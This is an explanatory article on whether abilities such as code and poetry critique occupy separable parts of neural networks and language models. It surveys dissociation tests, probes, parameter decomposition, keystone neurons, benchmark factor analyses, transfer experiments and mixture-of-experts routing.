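Removing either neuron corrupts both signals, so a damage matrix for neurons would suggest a shared substrate. Subtracting the part of the activity that lies along one diagonal erases one signal and leaves the other intact.

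Neurons that respond to a combination of things have *mixed selectivity*. People often confuse this with *superposition*, in which a network stores more functions than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. The two neurons above have mixed selectivity without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rotating a set of perpendicular directions can make every neuron respond to several things while the directions stay perpendicular. Adding a third function to the two neurons would create superposition. If arithmetic used neuron 1 alone, for example, its direction would lie at 45 degrees to both diagonals, and removing the code diagonal would halve the arithmetic signal. Superposition therefore makes functions harder to separate by any method, whereas mixed selectivity only hides their separation from tests on individual neurons.

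### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues built a test that looks for the diagonals. It takes the activations h of one layer, multiplies them by a matrix Q, and cuts the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

Block A is for one function, block B is for the other, and the last block holds everything else. The test has three levels, which differ in what Q may do:

- *Reordering.* Q can only sort the neurons into the three blocks. If this works, the functions use different neurons.
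- *Rotation.* Q can turn the whole space but has to preserve lengths and angles. This is enough for the two diagonals.
- *Invertible linear map.* Q can also stretch and shear the space, as long as the map can be undone. A limit on its *condition number*, the ratio between the most and least stretched directions, stops it from distorting the space too much.

The third level is for functions whose directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose code uses neuron 1 alone and poetry uses both neurons equally, so that the activations of neurons 1 and 2 are c + p and p. No rotation puts code and poetry on separate axes, but subtracting the second activation from the first gives exactly c, and the second is already p. Each level includes the one before it, so the interesting result is the most restricted level at which two functions can be separated.

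For small recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each time step, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, that had to produce the right answers y_A and y_B:

loss = error(f_A(z_A), y_A) + error(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λ × penalty

The penalty keeps Q within its level. The loss rewards each block for containing what its own task needs, but it does not measure whether the block also contains what the other task needs. The researchers tested that separately by setting one block to zero at every time step, mapping the activations back with the inverse of Q, and letting the network finish the trial.

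They summarise the damage with the *double-dissociation index*:

DDI = max(min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0)

S_A and S_B are the accuracy lost on each task when its own block is removed. C_A and C_B are the collateral losses, the accuracy lost on each task when the other task's block is removed. The index is positive only if the smaller S exceeds the larger C, which is stricter than the within-task comparison Davies recommends.

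One set of networks saw moving coloured dots, in effect, and had to report either the motion or the colour depending on a cue. Average accuracy over ten networks was as follows:

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314 and the collateral losses are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The scale runs to 1, but the index could hardly have exceeded 0.37 here, because each trial had two possible answers and a network reduced to guessing would still score 50%. Indexes from pairs of tasks with different guessing scores therefore can't be compared directly.

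Removing the remaining dimensions (last row) lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so the networks also relied on something that wasn't specific to either task. This result bears on whether there is a shared core, but the index doesn't include it.

### What reordering misses in recurrent networks

In the motion-and-colour networks, only the third level worked. Reordering and rotation both gave an index near zero, whatever the size of the blocks.

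The main experiment used networks with 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two that seem to have nothing in common: pointing away from a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained some networks with the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative, and some with tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. For each neuron they compared how much its activity varied during each task, and called it specialised if one task accounted for more than three quarters of the total variance. By this count 74% of the neurons in the softplus networks were specialised, but only 30% in the tanh networks. The double-dissociation index tells a similar story at the level of neurons, and a different one after that:

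| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing the neurons most specialised for one task damaged the other so much that the index fell to zero. Searching for a better way to sort the neurons raised it only to 0.08. Testing only neurons would therefore have wrongly suggested that the two tasks were inseparable. They are still less separable than in the softplus networks, where even single neurons separate the tasks better than the best linear map does in the tanh networks.

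Q has 65,536 adjustable entries, so it may be flexible enough to separate any two abilities. The researchers also saved Q every 100 rounds of training and kept the version that scored best on a rough estimate of the dissociation. This selection also favors finding a dissociation, although they computed the final index on new trials.

Their controls mostly address this worry for the recurrent networks. The index never exceeded 0.05 at any setting when one task contained the other (the same comparison of two stimuli, with and without a delay) or when two tasks shared their main computation. In the motion-and-colour networks, the learned maps averaged 0.26 in this experiment, compared with 0.001 for random maps with exactly the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. A flexible map evidently doesn't produce a double dissociation by itself.

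### Syntax and meaning in language models

The language experiments used a different training signal, because a pretrained model has no separate "syntax task" and "meaning task". Saha and colleagues took 3,900 sentences and gave each one two partners. One was a paraphrase, with the same meaning in a different form. The other, which a language model wrote, had the same grammatical form with different words. "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting", for example, has the same form as a sentence about whales breathing through blowholes. Training adjusted Q so that a sentence and its paraphrase were close together in the meaning block, and a sentence and its grammatical partner were close together in the syntax block. For each block the loss was

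loss = −log [exp(sim(x, partner)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, other)/τ)]

where sim measures the similarity of two sentences within that block, the sum runs over unrelated sentences, and τ is a constant.

The test used 627 other sentences. To test syntax, the researchers hid one grammatical partner among 70 paraphrases and checked whether it was the sentence's nearest neighbour. They did the reverse for meaning. The score for syntax is

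S₁ = (hits in the syntax block − hits in the meaning block) / (hits in the syntax block)

and the score for meaning, S₂, swaps the roles of the blocks. A score of 0 means that the two blocks do equally well, and 1 means that the wrong block never finds the partner.

| Model | Reordering: S₁, S₂ | Rotation: S₁, S₂ | Linear map: S₁, S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.95, 0.56 | 0.98, 0.80 |
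| Pythia, 410 million | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.79 |

In all three models, rotating the dimensions separates syntax from meaning far better than sorting them does. In GPT-2 XL, no way of sorting the dimensions separated the two at all, but after a linear map, the meaning block found the grammatical partner only about 5% as often as the syntax block did.

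This doesn't contradict the studies that found specialised neurons in language models, because the dimensions here come from the output of a late layer, averaged over all the words in the sentence, and are not feed-forward neurons.

The result for language models is also much weaker than it looks. When the researchers deleted a block from a recurrent network, the network failed at its task, but in the language models they only measured which sentences were near each other. The scores therefore show that information about syntax and information about meaning lie in different directions, but not whether a model that lost its syntax block would write ungrammatical sentences that still made sense. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the natural next step.

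Shared words could also explain part of the separation. Paraphrases tend to share vocabulary, as the researchers acknowledge, so the meaning block may partly record which content words a sentence contains. They argue that the syntax result is more striking because grammatical partners rarely have the same word in the same position. But the partners they print for the dolphin sentence all contain "through", "their" and "when", and comparing words by position misses shared words that are shifted by one token.

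The controls don't settle this, since Saha and colleagues report them only for recurrent and vision networks. The vision controls are good. With shuffled labels, the method found no separation between a picture's content and its artistic style. It also correctly found no separation between an image's content and the category of the digit it showed, since the content determines the category. In the ResNet family, the method hardly separated style from content. But some of the learned maps for images had condition numbers of around 10,000, which means that they stretched one direction 10,000 times as much as another. Such a map can magnify a signal so faint that the model itself may never use it. This is a serious problem if researchers only measure distances, but it hardly matters if they then delete the block and observe the effect.

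For language models, the most useful control would be to repeat the whole procedure on a model with random weights, where shared vocabulary alone would probably produce some separation.

### Why reading off a domain is not finding its machinery

The same problem affects *linear probes*, simple classifiers that look for a direction in activation space that distinguishes, say, biology questions from history questions. Armstrong and colleagues used these probes to identify a question's subject more than 85% of the time in models where they found no neurons dedicated to any subject.

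A model could use a single mechanism to recall facts about both biology and history. The input to that mechanism might still have a value of +1 along some direction for biology questions and −1 for history questions, because the questions contain different words. A probe that reads this direction would always identify the subject correctly, even though the model uses the same mechanism for both. The model may not even use the value, which could be what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing.

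In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion in each trial, and another for the colour. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, and each explained about 77% of the variation in what it predicted. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks did depend on motion and colour information, but it was spread over blocks of about 15 dimensions, so removing the most predictive direction left many others.

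Language models show similar gaps between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. The probe's accuracy therefore could not show where the model used the information, and interventions had their largest effect at a single early layer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily those that drove the model's behaviour.

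Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. The count was easy to read from some final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer, but probes could recover little about it from certain middle-layer activations, even though replacing those changed the answer. A probe's failure to distinguish code from poetry would therefore not prove that a model processes them identically.

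### Splitting the weights into parts

Directions in activation space describe the information a model has, while its weights determine what it does with that information. The weights can hide separate functions just as neurons can. Suppose that a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the weights in the last column, which are the sum of a code part and a poetry part:

| | Code part | Poetry part | Whole matrix |
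|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into output 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Weights into output 2 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 | 1, 3 |

The code part responds only to input along one diagonal, and the poetry part only to input along the other. All four weights serve both functions, so deleting any weight harms both, and no mask could separate them. Subtracting the code part from the weights, however, removes the code function and leaves the poetry function unchanged.

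Each part is a *rank-one* matrix, meaning it reads one direction and writes one direction. Any matrix can be split into such parts in endlessly many ways, nearly all of them meaningless. *Parameter decomposition* methods try to find the split the network uses. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed that the parts should add up to the original weights, that as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and that each should be as simple as possible. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate which parts matter for an input and runs the network on only the highest-scoring ones. It worked on toy networks, but how to scale it further was unsolved.

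*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps these aims but replaces the way of choosing parts. The version that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* builds on it and works roughly like this:

1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of many rank-one parts.
2. Train a second network to give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token of text.
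3. Multiply each part by a number m between g and 1. A part with g = 1 stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 can take any strength from off to fully on.
4. Adjust the parts and the importances so that the model's output hardly changes, while keeping the importances as low as possible.

In the stochastic method, the numbers in step 3 are random. Bushnaq and colleagues add a second set, optimised to do as much damage as possible.

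Step 3 also guards against the main weakness of learned masks: the search can build a sub-network that the model never used. For example, a decomposition could contain an artificial part for every text, each reproducing the right output when all the others are off. But if the supposedly unimportant parts can be turned back on in any combination, these artificial parts interfere with one another and the output changes.

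### What the parts turn out to be

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. It found 96 active parts. Suppressing one or two of them in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete and hardly affected the other. With the golf part suppressed, the model still completed a sentence about golf's most famous athlete with "Tiger Woods". The separation is very precise, but it covers only single facts recalled from athlete to sport, and two sentences are too few to show what else those parts do.

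Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed an entire tiny language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but the model used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 per token. The number of parts in use stayed about the same when they allowed for half to four times as many, which suggests that it depends more on the model than on the settings of the decomposition.

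Many of the parts have narrow roles, and a surprising number help to close brackets. After "< u , v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two parts from its feed-forward layers lowered this to 0.046, and the model switched to other closing symbols, which suggests that it still represented that a bracket was open but not which kind. Other parts have broad roles. One pair makes attention heads attend to the most recent tokens, and its two members were important on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, so any two of the model's abilities would share it. The pair also works across several heads, so switching off heads one at a time would not isolate it.

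In the bracket experiment, 14 parts were enough to predict the bracket when everything else was off, but they failed completely when an optimiser could switch the other parts partly on. A test of whether a small sub-network is sufficient may therefore miss most of what the model uses if it keeps the rest of the network off.

The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important parts on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The "unimportant" parts can also affect the output. When an optimiser adjusted them to disrupt it, the output held up moderately well after 20 steps but had collapsed by 160. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, since an optimiser can exploit random noise in circuits that the model isn't really using, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

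They also edited one part by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, even though they had picked the task because the model seemed to have parts for it.

Larger models are harder to split into meaningful parts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared methods for doing this on one weight matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To test whether a part had a recognisable theme, they showed a language model four texts on which that part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With parts from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the language model succeeded 20% and 22% of the time, so the parts had no recognisable theme on these models.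 Cao and colleagues reached 62% and 57% with their own method, which ties each part to a feature in the model's activations and checks the output of the matrix directly instead of the output of the whole model. Removing their parts from the Qwen matrix changed the intended features, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as removing random parts did.

This is progress in scale, but their method is less rigorous. It drops the requirement that unimportant parts can be turned back on in any combination, so it has less protection against parts that are artifacts of the search. They decomposed all 72 matrices only in GPT-2 small, where the parts again had small roles, such as responding to the token after a name or to American television networks.

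None of these studies has isolated anything as broad as programming. Such a capability would presumably consist of many parts across many layers, and the methods for grouping parts are still crude. Bushnaq and colleagues group parts that are important at the same token, which misses mechanisms whose steps happen at different places in the text. A first comparison may not need grouping, since a researcher could list the parts that matter for code and those that matter for poetry critique, then count the overlap. But the only language model that has been fully decomposed in this stricter way does few things well, one of which is closing brackets.

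## Evidence for a shared general-purpose substrate

Most of the tests so far are designed to find units that matter more for one task than for another, so they are poorly suited to finding units that every task needs. They still revealed a few, such as the universal attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Some researchers have tested for sharing directly by searching for neurons that are active whatever the task, checking whether models that are good at one thing are good at everything, and training a model on one subject to see whether it improves at others.

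### A few neurons that every task needs

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched 19 open models for what they call *keystone neurons*. They use "neuron" broadly, for any single row or column of a weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward block. Their search has four steps:

1. Give the model four prompts and let it write full answers. One tests general knowledge, one maths and one Python, and the last is a maths problem in Chinese.
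2. For each prompt, average the size of every neuron's activation over the whole answer.
3. Within each type of matrix in each layer, list the most active neurons for each prompt, and keep only those on all four lists.
4. Rank the remaining neurons by activation, and set larger and larger fractions of them to zero until the model collapses.

The number of keystone neurons ranged from 22 in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and was never more than 0.24% of the total. When the researchers repeated the search with new prompts of the same four kinds, 74–97% of the neurons were the same, measured by the Jaccard index. The table shows what happened to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with accuracy in percent:

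| Neurons removed | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (MATH500) | Multilingual maths (MGSM) | Python (EvalPlus) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 | 11.8 |
| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| 90 random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 | 11.8 |
| 90 with the largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 64.5 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| 14,272 random | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 19.0 |
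| 144,064 random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |

The search kept adding neurons until the model collapsed, so the collapse itself is less surprising than how few neurons it took. The search needed only 90, compared with about 144,000 when neurons were chosen at random.

But this doesn't show that the four abilities share any interesting computation. They could work quite differently and still all fail if the model lost something basic that they all depend on. The scores of 0 suggest that this happened. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still get about 25% by guessing. A score of 0 means that the model no longer gave answers the grader could read.

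Qwen3-8B also scored 0 on all four tests without its 126 keystone neurons, but its perplexity rose only from about 16 to between 20 and 24. It could still predict ordinary text fairly well, so it had probably lost more of its ability to write a usable answer than of its knowledge of maths or Python. A fairer test would compare the probabilities it gives to right and wrong answers, which doesn't require it to write anything.

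Some of the evidence favours shared computation. Ji and colleagues tested whether keystone neurons, which have large, steady activations, only supply a constant that later layers rely on. When they fixed each one at its average value, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 0 on everything, so the small variations matter. However, if a hypothetical neuron's activation averages 100 and varies by 5%, that variation may be larger than another neuron's entire activation. Freezing it could upset the scale of the whole residual stream even if the neuron carried no information about maths or code.

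The researchers also multiplied the neurons' outputs by different factors, and performance fell steeply whether they scaled the outputs up or down. However, they combined the four tests into one score, so the result doesn't show whether one ability failed before the others. If the neurons did reasoning that matters more for maths than for general knowledge, mild rescaling should harm maths first.

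In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems and updated only the keystone neurons' weights. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 50% on GSM8K and from 25% to 34% on Python. Changing a few neurons that both tasks use improved performance on both. But updating all the weights also raised accuracy, to 45% on GSM8K and 33% on Python, and the researchers did not compare these results with training an equal number of other neurons.

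Keystone neurons are compatible with the clean separation that Armstrong and colleagues found between languages, because their search left out the most active neurons.

### One number for many benchmarks

The second kind of evidence comes from comparing models. If all abilities draw on one substrate, a model with a better substrate should be better at everything. Researchers put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and usually rescale each column to have the same average and spread.

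*Principal component analysis* replaces the many columns with a few weighted sums. The first component uses the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible from model to model, and the second does the same with what is left over. If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

If every pair among 12 benchmarks has a correlation of 0.79, the first principal component explains 81% of the variance, so a large first component is just another way of describing high correlations.

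*Factor analysis* is similar, but assumes that hidden quantities produce the scores. With one factor, a model's score on benchmark i is

x_i = L_i × f + e_i

where f is the model's level on the factor, L_i (the *loading*) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e_i is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. Factor analysis tries to explain only the variance that benchmarks have in common, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with those from principal components. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often check whether each one explains more than it would in random data.

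In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, one each for comprehension, text prediction and reasoning. The sample was small for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

Studies with more models have mostly found one dominant dimension. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two such studies from 2024, one by Ruan and colleagues and one by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, report similar results for newer models.

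| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% by the first component |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by a single factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% by the first component |

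In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI used a more varied set of benchmarks and got a lower figure, with the first component explaining about half the variance. A second component, only borderline significant, picks out models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not much below the 0.79 within categories.

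*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Its method assumes a single capability number for each model rather than discovering one, but that number predicts most scores well. Zhu tested how much a single number leaves out by predicting scores on each of four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven. A plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was statistically reliable with linear prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

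### How separate abilities can correlate at 0.9

Imagine five products that each contain two separate networks, one that only writes code and one that only critiques poetry. A switch sends each request to the right network, so the two abilities share no parameters at all. Each developer divides its computing budget equally between the two networks, and each product has ten times the budget of the one before. In this invented table, the last two columns show how far each score is from what the budget predicts:

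| Product | Training compute | Code score | Poetry score | Code, relative to trend | Poetry, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 36 | 22 | +6 | −3 |
| B | 10 | 37 | 41 | −3 | +6 |
| C | 100 | 44 | 45 | −6 | 0 |
| D | 1,000 | 57 | 49 | −3 | −6 |
| E | 10,000 | 76 | 68 | +6 | +3 |

The code and poetry scores have a correlation of 0.90, and a single component explains 95% of their variance. But deleting the code network from any of these products would leave that product's poetry score unchanged. Removing the effect of compute, as in the last two columns, reduces the correlation to exactly zero.

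Epoch AI describes the same problem by contrasting two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work to improve each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths.

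Real scores depend heavily on model size and release date. Kearns found that the average correlation between scores on 19 reasoning tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after subtracting what model size predicted. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks correlate more when their results span a longer period, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Zhu subtracted the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate of that change is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

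Kearns also argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for language model size. Standard factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the common variance, while a statistical model that included size gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But that model also rescaled the scores to allow for a curved relationship with ability, and a version with the rescaling but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, which makes the factor's disappearance weak evidence about size, although the fall in the average correlation still stands.

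Correcting for compute can also remove too much. If more compute improves a shared core, which then improves both code and poetry, subtracting the effect of compute hides the core's role. A correlation that remains after the correction may only mean that some developers have better data for everything.

Factor analysis can also miss a shared core, because it only detects differences between models. If every model had an equally good core for reading English, the core would produce no differences in scores, so no factor would represent it, however much each model relied on it. Correlations between models help predict how a new model will score on a benchmark, but they provide almost no evidence about whether two abilities share parameters inside one model.

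### Training on one subject to improve another

A transfer experiment avoids the problem of compute by comparing versions of the same model. Suppose researchers train a model further on code alone and its poetry critiques improve. The two versions don't differ in size or release date, so neither can explain the improvement. The training must have changed weights that the model uses to write the critiques, so coding and critiquing poetry can't have entirely distinct parameters.

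Many of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy saw only maths problems, and a program checked its final answers. Another saw only chat prompts, and a second model, trained on human preferences, scored its replies. The table gives the results in percent:

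| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Code (MBPP) | Open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 26.5 |
| Maths | 79.8 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 79.4 |

Training on the maths problems raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, even though the problems included almost no programming. Training on chat prompts improved maths almost as much as training on maths problems did. If the training built new skills, this transfer would be very strong evidence for a shared substrate.

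Much of the gain in code, however, probably came from *elicitation*, meaning that the training got the model to use skills it already had. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started at 32.9% on HumanEval, well below the 4-billion-parameter model's 58.5%, but reached 87.2% after maths training. Its low starting score probably reflects frequent failures to answer in a usable way rather than a much weaker knowledge of Python. If so, almost any training that rewarded proper answers would probably have helped. The smaller model also scored 83.5% on HumanEval after training on only about 1,000 chat prompts, which is very little material for learning programming.

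Yin and colleagues argue that the models do reason better. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while formatting errors were already rare. The trained models also solved more problems from a hard mathematics competition, even when every model had 32 attempts at each problem. This is decent evidence that the gains in maths aren't simply a formatting effect, but it doesn't explain the much larger gains in code.

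### When transfer fails or does harm

The training method can matter more than the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths questions. They trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and the other with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

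| Training on maths | Maths (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Questions in conversation (CoQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 29.7 | 69.2 | 10.0 |
| Reinforcement | 87.8 | 40.6 | 70.0 | 28.2 |
| Imitation | 85.0 | 21.9 | 42.3 | 1.7 |

Two copies of a model, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement, both became much better at maths. The copy trained by reinforcement also became better at code, while the copy trained by imitation became worse at code and far worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 existing models, and report that imitation changed the models' activations and word choices more than reinforcement did.

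Training on maths can only damage conversation by changing weights that conversation uses, so this harm is also evidence that the abilities share weights, not that they are separate. The shared part may be quite shallow, though. For example, a model that learns to answer everything with a long derivation will do badly at short factual questions even if its knowledge is intact.

This argument doesn't apply when researchers change a model's pretraining data. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, with and without standalone programs. When they left the programs out, they added more of the other data to keep the total the same. The model trained with the programs was much better at programming but scored 14% lower on maths overall. It scored 23% lower on MATH and 47% lower on OlympiadBench, while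 GSM8K scores hardly changed.

Training on code may have interfered with learning maths, or the code may have displaced maths text. In a hypothetical collection that is 20% code and 10% maths, removing the code and scaling up the rest raises the share of maths to 12.5%, so the model trains on a quarter more maths. Two networks with no shared parameters would show the same trade-off if they had to divide a fixed amount of text between them.

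In the same study, maths data raised scores by 37% on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, but lowered them by 17% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a piece of code does. If maths and all programming tasks relied on a shared substrate, maths data should have raised both scores, although displacement may again explain the loss.

Earlier studies had found that code improves reasoning in general. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the code in those studies included mixed material, such as web pages and programs with explanations around them. They kept such material in both of their own collections and removed only bare programs. They think the benefit came from worked reasoning in a mixture of code, English and maths. If so, some apparent transfer from "code" to English reasoning is ordinary learning from English.

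Transfer can fail even when the underlying problems are alike. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model on maths problems written either as code or in plain English. The copy trained on code scored 58.5% on problems in code and 24.0% on problems in English. The copy trained on English scored 48.5% on code and 40.5% on English. What the code-trained copy learned was of limited use on problems in English, which resembles Csordás and colleagues' finding that a small network learned addition twice.

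Distillation can also produce misleading evidence of transfer. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes answers and learns from a stronger teacher's predictions for each token. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that this improved students' maths even when all the questions were about code or science. Changing the teacher made a larger difference than changing the subject of the questions. The student may therefore have learned the teacher's mathematical habits directly, without transfer from its own knowledge of code.

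*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can first improve a model's reasoning on unfamiliar problems and then erode it, and that later reinforcement learning mainly restores what was lost. Measuring only the reinforcement learning stage would make this recovery look like transfer.

None of these experiments measured poetry critique. Open-ended chat is perhaps the nearest of the tests above, and maths training improved it much less than chat training did. Detecting parody is closer, since it takes some feeling for style. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* cites an experiment in which models trained to reason by reinforcement learning could be worse at detecting parody than the models they started from.

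## Models trained to keep abilities apart

Researchers don't know how separate any two abilities are inside an ordinary model, so they can't check their tests of separability against a known answer. They come closer to having one with models trained to keep particular abilities in particular parts. These models also show how cleanly abilities can be separated, and with what drawbacks.

### How a mixture-of-experts model picks its experts

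A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller blocks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, describe the standard procedure:

1. A small set of weights called the router gives each expert a score for the token's current vector x.
2. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights p that add up to 1.
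3. The k experts with the largest weights process x, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each active expert's output by its weight and adds up the results. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

In symbols,

output = Σ p_i E_i(x) + E_shared(x)

where the sum runs over the k chosen experts. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for four experts become weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the model uses the experts with weights of 0.64 and 0.24 and skips the rest.

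Nothing in this procedure tells the router to sort tokens by capability, and one part of training can discourage it. Developers want every expert to do a similar amount of work, so they add a *load-balancing* penalty:

penalty = n Σ f_i P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average weight the router gives it. Suppose a model has four experts, one each for code, news, fiction and science, and the router sends each token only to the matching expert, with a weight of 1. If the four kinds of text are equally common, each f and P is 1/4 over the whole collection, and the penalty is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1, the value for an even spread. But in a batch that contains only code, the code expert gets every token and the penalty rises to 4. Developers often compute the penalty over a few documents at a time, which pushes the model to spread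 each document across many experts.

Computing the penalty over many documents removes most of this conflict, but it still ties an expert's load to how common its subject is. With 128 evenly loaded experts, each handles about 0.8% of the work. Poetry critique surely makes up much less of the training text than that, so an expert for it alone would be nearly idle. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) avoids the problem by giving a small model equal amounts of text in languages with different scripts. This setup is useful for studying routers but unlike real training data.

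### What the experts specialise in

In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, a text's broad subject explains little of the routing. Researchers studying Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, found in 2024 that its experts received similar mixes of text from different parts of the Pile, and concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the analysis on a newer model with much the same result. The paper suggests that each expert handles a scattered set of very narrow topics, which would average out within broad categories.

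Wang and colleagues trained a standard model and grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the tokens of a single document were scattered across many groups.

Token identity is only part of the explanation, though. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that the same token types use different neurons in different domains. The comparison covers only 6 to 11 token types, because few appear in every domain. The study also finds that single experts contain neurons for several domains, so two abilities could share an expert but use different neurons inside it.

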